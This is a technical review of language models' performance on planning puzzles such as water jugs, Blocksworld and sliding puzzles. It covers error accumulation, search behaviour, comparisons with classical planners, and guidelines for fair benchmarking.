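GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% at 10 swaps to 34% at 30. A constant error rate fitted this curve worse than one that grows with each step. In the fitted version, the error rate starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, which gives

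P(no error in d steps) ≤ exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

The limit on the success rate is 78% at 10 steps, 50% at about 22 and 35% at 30. A 95% success rate is possible only up to about 2.4 steps. Unlike simple accumulation of errors, this account includes a squared term, which makes later steps riskier than earlier ones.

That rise is better established than its explanation. Guo and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much information one layer of attention can retrieve, assuming that the stored pieces of information are nearly uncorrelated. For a model with the published dimensions of GPT-3, the limit is about 18,425 bits. Specifying the order of 16 items takes only 44.3 bits, so this limit can't explain the models' failures, as the researchers point out.

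They suggest instead that attention spreads more thinly over a longer chain, so each step retrieves the state less clearly. In open models, they found that attention spread out more with every step and that accuracy was lower where it was more spread out. However, both change with the length of the chain, so the spread need not cause the drop in accuracy. They estimate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors, and they attribute the rest to weakening attention on the important tokens, which they did not measure. They also found that an error at one step raised the chance of an error at the next, so part of the increase may come from earlier errors causing later ones.

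Three attempts to raise accuracy had little effect. Giving the model the exact length of the shortest plan added 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points, and encouraging longer reasoning added about 1 point. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions added 0.9 points on puzzles of more than 20 swaps. Guo and colleagues take these results as signs of a limit in the architecture. But a fine-tuning test with one small model and 5,000 examples is weak evidence for that conclusion, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that larger tests would be necessary.

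They also write that extended reasoning causes the failures. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the puzzles with longer chains were also harder. When they encouraged more reasoning on the same puzzles, accuracy rose slightly.

The horizon of 19 to 31 steps applies only to these models under these settings. Visible answers were limited to 8,192 tokens, and o3 and o3-mini ran at medium effort, so their horizons are lower bounds. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding is easier than solving these puzzles because the state is one number and a model can group the numbers in any order. Still, the gap between models released within months of each other makes a fixed limit near 30 steps unlikely.

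### Exploring without a system

A model can track every state correctly and still miss the plan because it never tries the right branch. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models wander through the possibilities instead of searching them systematically. They call a written exploration systematic if it has three properties:

- *validity*: each state follows from the one before by a legal move
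- *effectiveness*: the exploration reaches at least one goal
- *necessity*: nobody could delete a state without breaking the sequence or losing a goal or dead end that it had found

This definition is too strict in places. Breadth-first search fails it because it goes from (3, 0) to (0, 5), and no single action connects those states. An exploration of an unsolvable puzzle also fails because it can't reach a goal, even if it proves that no plan exists. The definition is more useful as a checklist for a chain of thought than as a standard for search methods.

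Lu and colleagues tested models on eight computational tasks, including the Game of 24, using a fixed format that let a program check each step for errors. Some models skipped parts of the search or returned to the wrong point after a dead end. One Game of 24 puzzle used the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, which can be solved as 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept retrying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19. QwQ-32B repeated one loop 90 times and used up its tokens without giving an answer.

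Skipping does more harm than revisiting, because a revisited state costs only tokens, whereas a skipped branch may contain the only plan. Lu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a tree that has two branches at every decision and m solutions at depth d. If the model keeps the branch leading to a solution with probability q at each decision, then

P(at least one solution found) = 1 − (1 − qᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ

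The table shows the result for q = 90%.

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 30 | 5% | 38% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 6% |

With ten solutions, the model looks almost perfect up to depth 10, then fails quickly as depth increases. A benchmark of shallow puzzles with many solutions would therefore miss this weakness. The real decline could start sooner, because the formula treats the ten solutions as independent, while one mistake on a shared early branch would lose every solution on that branch.

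In a numerical test, Lu and colleagues asked six models to list every distinct order of a set of items, some of them identical. As the number of orders grew, every model found a smaller share of them, even o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Output limits may have contributed. Listing all 5,040 orders of seven different items takes more than 35,000 tokens at one token per item, but the three open models that the researchers ran themselves could write at most 32,768.

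A chain of thought does contain a record of visited states, because everything the model has written is still in its context. The difficulty is consulting that record at the right moment. Huang and colleagues tried to make this easier by giving models four files to track unexplored states, visited states, dead ends and candidate answers. Seven of the eight models that could use this setup did no better overall than with an ordinary chain of thought. They often gave wrong or incomplete answers after many rounds of bookkeeping. These were fairly small open models, and larger ones might use the files better.

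A two-jug puzzle has only two useful routes, so a model has little opportunity to wander. Puzzles with three jugs are a better test. The frontier models that Corrêa and colleagues tested found valid plans for much larger tasks, but a valid plan doesn't show whether a model explored systematically or guessed well early on.

### Familiar patterns in place of a procedure

A model may also answer by matching the puzzle to something similar in its training data. The most direct evidence comes from the altered puzzles discussed earlier, where many models gave the solution to the famous version. In the 2024 Blocksworld experiments, too, worked examples helped mainly on problems that closely resembled them. If models rely on such matches, they should be good at common local steps, such as pouring from one jug into another, and worse at questions that require checking the whole state space.

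Huang and colleagues found such a split in July 2026. They used ACPBench Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about planning problems, and a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates abilities and difficulties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The version that best balanced fit and simplicity had two separate abilities:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

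Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns each difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on one part and a 10% chance on the other succeeds only 9.5% of the time.

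The researchers call the abilities *operational reasoning* and *structural enumeration*. Operational reasoning covers questions such as which actions are legal now and what state a given action produces. Structural enumeration covers questions about all possible sequences of actions, such as whether any of them leads to (1, 2) or which facts must become true in every successful plan. Operational reasoning improved with larger models and with chain of thought, but structural enumeration barely changed.

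To locate the difficulty, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, verified list of reachable states. On questions about which facts can become true, its accuracy rose from 56.9% with ordinary chain of thought to 70.0%. A false list lowered accuracy, and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, so the gain came from the list's content. They conclude that the model can read such a list but can't produce one.

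That conclusion fits one kind of question better than the others. On questions about facts that every plan must achieve, the full list changed accuracy only from 53.8% to 52.3%. On questions about which actions can ever become possible, accuracy rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%. Something besides listing the states must make those questions hard. The study also shows which ability is weaker in these open models, but it does not establish that recalled patterns are the reason.

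*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) examines the internals of Gemma 2 9B models fine-tuned on plans for Blocksworld with three to five blocks and for a simple delivery puzzle. The models solved about 99% of new puzzles of the same size without writing out the states between actions.

The researchers then tested whether these models had acquired a *world model*, an internal representation of the puzzle's states and rules. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that try to predict a fact from the numbers inside the network. The probes distinguished legal from illegal actions almost perfectly and could detect whether the robot arm was empty, but they were poor at identifying which block was on which. The arrangement of blocks makes up most of a Blocksworld state, so the world model was only partial.

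On larger puzzles, performance came close to collapse. These are the shares of puzzles in which the model reached the goal, by type of training plan:

| Blocks | Planner-generated plans | Random moves without repeated states | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 53% | 0% |
| 7 | 31% | 28% | 0% |
| 8 | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| 10 | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The probes could still identify legal actions in these larger puzzles, so the models had information about the rules but could not use it to produce a long enough plan. Breadth-first search doesn't have this problem because it uses the same code for legal moves with three blocks or ten, though it eventually runs out of time or memory as the puzzles grow.

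Training on plain random moves may have failed partly because those plans had at most five actions. More importantly, the models in this comparison wrote only actions, with no chain of thought. Their failure shows that a model can solve puzzles of one size by learning something narrower than the general procedure, but it is little evidence of how a modern reasoning model would do, since that model can work through the states in writing.

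### Whether the written steps reflect the computation

A model's answer may not follow from its chain of thought. Separately, the chain may not reflect the computation inside the network.

The first is easy to observe. Lu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried many combinations in a Game of 24 puzzle but listed only a few of them when it had to summarise its attempts. In the *Beyond Forgetting* transcript, Qwen3-4B similarly left four actions out of a correct jug plan.

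Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal activations of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was correct, then compared the probes' predictions with what the models wrote. The probes were right 66% of the time and the models 50%. In 32% of cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. The difference was especially large for questions about the state an action produces, where the probes were right 88% of the time.

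Emami and colleagues saw something similar in models trained on planner-generated plans. The models contained a nearly perfect signal of which actions were legal, yet they gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one on only 9% of Blocksworld plans. Training on random moves raised this to 80%, probably because random moves show many legal actions, while planner-generated plans show one good action at each point.

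These results show that a wrong statement in the text doesn't prove that the relevant information was missing from the network. It doesn't follow that the model had worked out the answer and wrote something else, because a probe learns from labelled examples and may pick up information that the model never uses. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the signal affected the model's choice of action.

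The validator's report of the first wrong step, then, tells an experimenter where the text went wrong but not why. Changing the puzzle and comparing success rates gives better evidence of the cause:

| Explanation | Change to the jug test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated error | keep jugs of 5 and 14 litres but raise the plan length from 4 to 14 actions | success falls gradually, roughly as pᴸ |
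| Losing the state | restart the puzzle in a new conversation from a correct state halfway through | the model completes the second half much more often |
| Unsystematic exploration | add a third jug but keep the shortest plan the same length | success falls, and the chain skips or repeats states |
| Recalled patterns | rename the jugs or change one condition of a famous puzzle | success falls although the puzzle is no harder to search |

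No single change is decisive. Adding a third jug, for instance, also gives the model another number to track. But if one change has a large effect and the other three have almost none, the experimenter has a good idea of where to look for the cause of the errors.

### What written steps make possible

None of these explanations proves that a chain of thought must fail. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of successive operations per token. Writing out intermediate results removes this limit, because each result becomes input for the next token. Sinha and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers need these written steps for tasks with many dependent operations.

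In one experiment, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers from the word list when they had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100.

In principle, a chain of thought could carry out breadth-first search by writing down the queue and the list of visited states. For jugs of 3 and 5 litres, the search tries at most 96 actions, which would take about 2,000 tokens at 20 tokens each. For the 8-puzzle, it can try about 484,000 moves. Writing out the resulting boards at one token per square would take more than 4 million tokens, far beyond the budgets in the experiments above. On puzzles of that size, a model must explore only the promising states, as planners do.

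Theory of this kind also concerns what some transformer could compute with suitable internal settings. It does not establish whether training produces those settings, which researchers can investigate by changing the training data.

### Training on search, failure and recovery

Most worked solutions show only the successful route. A model trained on them gets few examples of recognising a dead end and returning to an earlier choice. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, trained small models on the dead ends as well.

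A 2025 theory by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua gives two conditions under which a model can learn to search efficiently. The model must have at least some fixed chance of proposing a correct next step. When a branch fails, the model must also return to the latest point from which a solution is still possible. If it goes back only one step, it may still be in a branch with no solution, and if it goes back too far, it discards useful work.

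The training starts with correct solutions, which teach the model to add a step, give an answer or backtrack in a fixed format. The model then explores puzzles while a validator checks its steps. Finally, it trains on both the successful branches and the failed ones, where the correct response is to backtrack to a specified step. Beresnev and colleagues compared the resulting model with one trained only on correct solutions.

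| Task | Model | Gain in puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.7 points |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | Qwen3-4B | 17 points |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, hardest level | Qwen3-4B | 18 points |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 12 blocks | a small language model | 13 points |

In the hidden graph task, the model looks for a route through a network but sees only the moves available from its current position. A legal move may turn out to be a mistake several moves later, so the model must be able to recover. The training helped most on this task. The gain was smaller in Blocksworld, perhaps partly because the solver can undo any move. The Blocksworld test was also demanding because it required plans of up to 42 actions after training on plans of at most 16.

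The improvement shows that some unsystematic exploration comes from training data that leaves out failure, not only from the transformer's design. It doesn't show that the model learned to keep a record of its search unaided, because during the test a separate program stored the numbered steps, checked that each backtrack led to a valid step, and removed the failed branch from the model's context. In some versions, the program also inserted a short note about why the branch had failed, to make the model less likely to try it again.

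## Comparing model and search on equal terms

Li and colleagues' solver found working layouts for 992 of 1,000 rail puzzles. GPT-6.1 Sol found them for 668 on its first attempt and for 909 within five attempts. However, the solver received the exact contents of every cell and had up to 600 seconds per puzzle, while the model received a picture, had a limit on its output, and saw images of what went wrong after each failure. An evaluator can remove some of these differences and should report any that remain.

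### What differs and what to do about it

| | Search program | Language model | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a formal encoding that a person wrote | the same encoding, a story or a picture | give both the same encoding, or count the work of writing it |
| Limit | time and memory | tokens and attempts | report results at several limits on each side |
| Guarantee | valid plans, and sometimes shortest plans or a proof that none exists | none | validate every plan, and choose a planner that does the same job |
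| Earlier knowledge | whatever its programmers built in | whatever was in its training data | generate new instances |
| Cost | often less than a cent per instance | cents or dollars per instance | report the cost per solved instance |

The right input depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. If the model and the search program both receive the puzzle in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, the comparison measures only planning. If the model instead receives a story about jugs and a tap, it must also work out the rules. A fair comparison is then with a programmer who uses a search program, and the time the programmer spends encoding the puzzle should count toward the search time.

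Nobody has an exchange rate between minutes and tokens. An evaluator can instead show how many instances each side solves as its limit rises.

Guarantees are harder to equalise. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues call methods that ask a model for a plan in one go "unsound and incomplete by their very nature", meaning that they can return invalid plans and can fail to find a plan when one exists. A validator fixes only the first problem, and it can't tell whether a plan is as short as possible. Incompleteness matters less on large tasks, where a planner with a time limit may also return nothing.

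The choice of instances can favour either the model or the search. Debnath and colleagues used only instances that breadth-first search had already solved, so their symbolic solver scored 100% by construction. Organisers of planning competitions, by contrast, want tasks that are difficult for the best current planners.

Based on Li and colleagues' figures, running GPT-6.1 Sol on their 200 hardest puzzles cost about $167 at list prices. It solved 119, which is $1.40 per solved puzzle. GPT-6 Astra cost about $332 and solved 79, or $4.20 each. If a processor core rents for 5 cents an hour, ten minutes of search costs less than 1 cent.

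### Frontier models against competition-winning planners

Corrêa and colleagues handled most of these differences with care. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains (types of puzzle with their own rules) from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks are much larger than those in earlier tests of language models. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks and can be solved in 16 actions or fewer, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some have plans of more than 1,000 actions.

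Models and planners received the same PDDL files. The models' prompt also contained two solved tasks from other domains and a short checklist with reminders that every action must be legal and that the plan must end in a goal state. The models had no tools and one attempt per task, and each could write up to its provider's default output limit. VAL checked their plans.

The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline in research on planning with language models. DecStar won the competition's track for finding a plan quickly, and Scorpion Maidu won the track for *satisficing* planning, in which any valid plan counts but higher-quality plans score higher.

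| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (paint a floor with robots) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Spanner (collect spanners and tighten nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
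| Miconic (carry passengers in a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collect samples and images on a planet) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto marked squares) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport (deliver packages by vehicle) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| **All 360 tasks** | **204** | **227** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **231** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, and GPT-5 solved one more than the planner LAMA. In the same test, the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 solved 0 and 20 tasks. GPT-5's longest valid plan had 1,729 actions, for a task about operating a lift.

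Results differed widely between domains, which the totals don't show. The models did best where a plan repeats a few kinds of action, as in Childsnack and Spanner. The planners still led in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport (with ordinary names). The overall ranking depends on which domains are in the test. Scorpion Maidu would have beaten Gemini by 211 to 201 if Childsnack had been left out, and Gemini would have won by 229 to 203 without Rovers.

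### Recognising a disguised puzzle

When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings, the number of tasks solved fell to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 152 for GPT-5, and from 157 to 93 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The planners' results stayed the same.

Gemini's visible reasoning shows that it recognised some of the disguised domains by their structure. For example, it worked out that a puzzle about pushing things around a grid was Sokoban. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. In the domains it recognised, it may have drawn on similar tasks from its training data.

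Recognition does not seem to have been decisive. Gemini's total fell from 104 to 97 (about 7%) in the four domains it recognised, and from 141 to 134 (about 5%) in the four it never recognised. If recognition had kept its score up, the drop should have been smaller in the domains it recognised. Training data may still have helped in all eight domains, since they were public and a model can apply a learned method without naming the puzzle.

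In *Position*, planning researchers Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue that obfuscated tests are unreliable because meaningless or misleading names may confuse a language model for reasons unrelated to planning. They prefer entirely new domains. Their objection applies mainly to low scores, though, since confusion can't easily explain Gemini's 231.

### Why models can rival planners and still fail small puzzles

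Five blocks can stand on a table in 501 different arrangements. A search program can list them all almost instantly, so it always succeeds, and a model can at best tie. With 477 blocks, a single tower can be stacked in 477! different orders, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and too many for any program to list. A planner therefore has to rely on its heuristic, and it reaches the 30-minute limit without a solution if the heuristic leads it in an unhelpful direction.

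A solver that knows a suitable rule doesn't need to search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom up. Katz and colleagues point out that this method solves every Blocksworld instance, and they warn against generalizing about planning from such domains. Following the rule for 1,000 actions is still difficult for a language model, because even rare errors add up over so many steps.

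Sokoban fits this explanation. The planners did better on it, and it requires looking ahead because a box pushed into a corner can never come out. Miconic fits less well, because Gemini failed 9 of the 45 tasks even though carrying the passengers one at a time always works. It may have failed because some of the plans are so long.

The source of the tasks also affects the comparison. According to Katz and colleagues, competition organisers pick instances that challenge the best planners of the day and have sometimes designed domains around a known weakness of popular methods. Scorpion Maidu's 65% partly reflects that policy. Two-jug puzzles are too small to challenge a search program in this way. Even two jugs of about a million litres each have only around 4 million reachable states, which a program can cover in 40 seconds at 100,000 states per second. Finding the size at which a model overtakes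 search requires a puzzle whose state space grows much faster.

### Guidelines for research on planning with language models

Corrêa and colleagues based their design on guidelines from Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025), in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, which became the 2026 *Position* paper. Katz and colleagues argue that work on language models keeps repeating mistakes that planning researchers learned to avoid decades ago. Among other things, they ask researchers to:

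- define the states, actions, goal and what counts as a solution
- generate new instances, and make sure that the harder ones really need longer plans
- check plans with an independent validator instead of another language model
- name the planner's exact configuration, including whether it looks for a shortest plan
- report time, memory, model calls and retries
- compare planners that offer the same guarantees, on the same hardware

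No study can compare a commercial model with a planner on fully equal hardware and guarantees. Nobody outside Google can run Gemini on a processor core with 8 GiB of memory, and checking its plans with a validator doesn't give it a planner's guarantees. Corrêa and colleagues came as close as they could by choosing planners that also accept any valid plan. They acknowledge the difference in computing resources. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, whereas the planners typically solve a task within seconds on one core.

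Katz and colleagues also object to counting solved tasks when plans differ in quality. The competition's satisficing track scores each valid plan c*/c, where c is its cost and c* is the lowest known cost, and scores an unsolved task 0. For the jugs of 3 and 5 litres, the six-action plan would score 1 and the eight-action plan 6/8 = 0.75. Corrêa and colleagues' main results don't use this score, so Gemini got full credit for plans that put every block on the table, even where that was wasteful.

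### How often models find a shortest plan

In Blocksworld, the put-everything-down rule produces a valid plan quickly, but finding a shortest plan is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large instances. *LeanPlan* (2026) tests Scorpion, a leading planner for shortest plans, on 90 Blocksworld tasks from the 2023 competition. Scorpion solved 11 of them in its recommended configuration with 300 seconds per task.

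Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, examined how close Google's Gemini 3 Pro comes to shortest plans. They built Blocksworld instances whose shortest plan length follows from a formula. Certain blocks, scattered among many towers, must end up in one new tower. If at most one of these blocks is in each starting tower and the lowest is already on the table, the shortest plan has

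C = Σ 2 × depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

actions, where n is the number of goal blocks and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b. Each covering block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down. Every goal block except the lowest takes two more. In one instance, seven blocks cover one goal block and three cover the other, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

The comparison included LAMA and A* with a heuristic called LM-Cut, which guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes. These are the counts from the study's appendix:

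| Instances | Number | Gemini 3 Pro: valid | Gemini 3 Pro: shortest | LAMA: valid | LAMA: shortest | A*: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever taller towers, one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ever more towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ever more towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Height, towers and goal blocks all increasing | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

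Gemini solved more instances than either planner in every group, and 43 of its 61 valid plans were as short as possible, although the prompt never asked for a shortest plan. Only three of the four groups were also tested in a version that disguised the blocks as points in a graph, and Gemini did about as well on those.

Gemini tracked the optimum less closely than the "near-perfect precision" Bohnet and colleagues describe. On puzzles with one goal block in each of many towers, 5 of its 14 valid plans were longer than necessary, and one had 456 actions when 268 would have been enough. The paper's main text also reports a success rate of about 58% for both groups of puzzles in which the number of towers increases, but the counts in its appendix give 33% and 36%.

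The planners' low scores also deserve less weight, because the planners had only 60 seconds per instance, one thirtieth of what Corrêa and colleagues allowed. A short program could find shortest plans for most of these instances in a fraction of a second by following a simple rule, uncovering each goal block in turn and adding it to the new tower. LAMA and A* are general programs without this rule built in. Gemini had either learned the rule in training or worked it out during the task, and in its reasoning summaries it lists the blocks above each goal block before clearing them.

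When two goal blocks shared a tower, the best order of moves was less obvious. In these puzzles, Gemini's valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary, and LAMA found as many shortest plans as Gemini did.

### Newer models on sliding puzzles

The strongest evidence on later models comes from sliding puzzles, where no familiar rule gives a shortest plan. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested seven models in October 2026, including OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The test used 320 boards of 4 × 4 squares, some with up to three blocked squares. The shortest solutions had 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. Each model tried every board three times without tools, and the prompt asked for a shortest solution.

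| Model | Valid plans | Shortest plans | Average extra moves in valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

The top three models each produced 960 valid plans in 960 attempts. Even counting only one attempt per board, 320 successes in a row indicate a success rate above 99% for boards of this kind. A year earlier, Schepanowski and Ling's best model had solved at most 30% of much smaller 8-puzzles without feedback. The boards are not directly comparable, but their differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

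Plan length is a different matter. Cheng and Ling multiply three quantities to get one score:

SPE = R × Q × E

R is the share of plans with no illegal move, Q is the share of those that reach the goal, and E is the average of shortest length divided by actual length among the successes. Their product is the competition's c*/c score averaged over all attempts, with failures counted as 0. Astra scored 0.830 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.344. Astra's R and Q were both 1, so it lost points only for extra moves. On boards whose shortest solution was 40 moves, its E was 0.63, or roughly 63 moves per plan.

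On a separate set of boards with 50- and 60-move solutions, Astra again solved every one but averaged 71 extra moves. The number of extra moves increased with the distance to the goal.

These boards are unusually easy for search. To be certain of the shortest length, Cheng and Ling kept only boards with a solution in which every move brings a tile one step closer to its place. A* with the matching distance estimate therefore never has to follow a move that takes a tile farther away. A model could have used the same shortcut, so its extra moves count more heavily against it. Ordinary boards often require moving tiles away from their places first, so the perfect scores may not carry over to them.

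These results don't carry over to every puzzle. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles involving things such as mazes, pipes and knots, GPT-6 Astra solved 81.9% of the easy planning puzzles but only 17.7% of the hard ones. People solved 99.9% of the easy ones.

Katz and colleagues would reject part of this evidence. They call it "meaningless to measure" how often a method without a guarantee returns a shortest plan, and planning competitions disqualify an optimal planner that returns a longer one. That standard is right for someone who needs a guarantee. But a user who only wants a reasonably short plan has good reason to care whether a model's plans are typically 5% or 60% too long, and the average of c*/c measures this without implying any guarantee.

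### A checklist for published comparisons

Katz, Kokel and colleagues' poster for *Position* summarizes their advice to researchers in six points. Readers judging a finished study need to check a few more things, because a study can follow all six points and still test an obsolete model or rely on a single run. The table applies a longer list of this kind to two claims from 2026. Debnath and colleagues write that language models "perform poorly on classical planning", and Corrêa and colleagues write that frontier models rival the best planners.

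| Question | Debnath and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which models did they test? | Qwen 2.5-72B, from 2024 | seven, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| What counts as success? | any valid plan | any valid plan |
| What did the model receive? | PDDL | PDDL, two examples and a checklist |
| How much could it write? | 2,048 tokens | the provider's default maximum |
| What limits did the solver have? | none in the comparison with the model | 30 minutes and 8 GiB |
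| Where did the instances come from? | a new generator, keeping small ones that search had solved | new tasks on the scale of a planning competition |
| Who checked the plans? | a simulator written for the study | VAL |
| How many attempts per instance? | apparently one | one |
| Did they measure the cost? | no | only in general terms |

Debnath and colleagues' general verdict fails at the first question. They support it by citing a 2023 paper for the claim that frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard planning tasks. In their own experiment, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5% of 40 Blocksworld instances, even though it is an older model and had little room to reason. The experiment establishes the narrower point that this model relied heavily on familiar words, since its success rate on the same instances fell to 40% when they replaced every name.

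Present-tense claims about language models often rest on old evidence. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) doubts that language models can plan outside familiar domains, based on results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The tasks were colouring a graph, packing a knapsack and finding a shortest round trip. The first two are not planning problems in the sense used here, because the order of the choices doesn't matter.

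Corrêa and colleagues' claim is much better supported, if "rival" means "solve about as many large tasks when any plan will do". The results don't establish that Gemini is ahead. Gemini solved 45 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu across the four domains where it led and 34 fewer across the other four, a net lead of 11, so their results differed on at least 79 tasks. If each had been equally likely to win each of those tasks, a gap of 11 or more would still arise by chance at least a quarter of the time. The single attempt per task adds to the doubt. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with meaningless names than with ordinary ones, which probably reflects variation between runs.

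A user can also run all three planners on every task. Together they would have solved at least 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini, because that is the total when only the best planner in each domain is counted. At 5 cents per core-hour, running all three would cost at most $27.

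## Letting the model write or call the search

A model that makes mistakes when it works through a jug puzzle in writing may still be able to translate the puzzle correctly into code or a formal description, which a search program then uses to find the plan. In an ordinary comparison between a model and search, a person does this translation.

### What the model has to supply

For jugs of a and b litres and a target of g, the breadth-first search loop needs a starting state, a function that lists the legal actions and their results, and a goal test:

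```
start = (0, 0)

def successors(x, y):
    p = min(x, b - y)
    q = min(y, a - x)
    return [("fill small",  (a, y)),  ("fill large",  (x, b)),
            ("empty small", (0, y)),  ("empty large", (x, 0)),
            ("small into large", (x - p, y + p)),
            ("large into small", (x + q, y - q))]

def is_goal(x, y):
    return x == g or y == g
```

This code serves every two-jug puzzle that starts with empty jugs, because only a, b and g change.

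Suppose the model encodes "pour from one jug into the other" as allowing any whole number of litres to be poured. With jugs of 3 and 5 litres and a target of 4, the search returns a two-step plan to fill the large jug and then pour 1 litre into the small one. The plan ends at (1, 4), and the program reports it as a shortest plan. The search correctly solved a puzzle about jugs with markings, but the intended puzzle has unmarked jugs.

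Cao and colleagues define exactly what the code has to get right. Let T(s) be the set of legal actions in state s, each with its true result. The successor function is

- sound if succ(s) ⊆ T(s) for every state, so that it lists nothing illegal
- complete if succ(s) ⊇ T(s) for every state, so that it leaves nothing out

Similarly, a sound goal test rejects every state that is not a goal, and a complete one accepts every goal state. The partial pour makes the successor function unsound, which leads to plans that don't work. Incompleteness can be harder to notice. If the model leaves out pouring the large jug into the small one, every remaining action is still legal, so a validator accepts the resulting plans. But when the goal is 4 litres, the search now finds the eight-action route and wrongly reports it as the shortest.

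These definitions assume that someone knows the true T(s). A puzzle given only as a story may have more than one reasonable reading. "Measure 4 litres" could mean 4 litres in one jug or 4 litres in total. If the goal test adds up both jugs, the search returns a seven-action plan that ends at (3, 1), which is correct only on the second reading. The search guarantees its answer for the encoding it receives, and only a person can confirm that the encoding matches the intended puzzle.

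### How much of the program the model should write

An early test asked models for the whole search program. Borazjanizadeh, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Labyrinth*, introduced SearchBench, which has 1,107 instances of 11 kinds of search problem, including water jugs. They altered the rules of familiar puzzles so that models could not simply repeat a known solution. These are the results for GPT-4, the strongest model they tested:

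| Method | Correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Direct answer in text | under 1% |
| Chain of thought, with four worked examples | 1.4% |
| Python program, no examples | 11.7% |
| A* program, with four worked examples | about 17% |
| A* program in two stages, with tests and retries | 57.1% |

GPT-4 is long out of date, so the differences between methods matter more than the scores. Most of the gain came in the last row, where the researchers ran each program and asked for another if it crashed or returned the wrong type of output. These tests did not check whether the program followed the puzzle's rules correctly. The programs found optimal solutions for only 28.6% of all instances, half as many as they solved correctly. A correct A* program with a suitable heuristic always finds an optimal solution.

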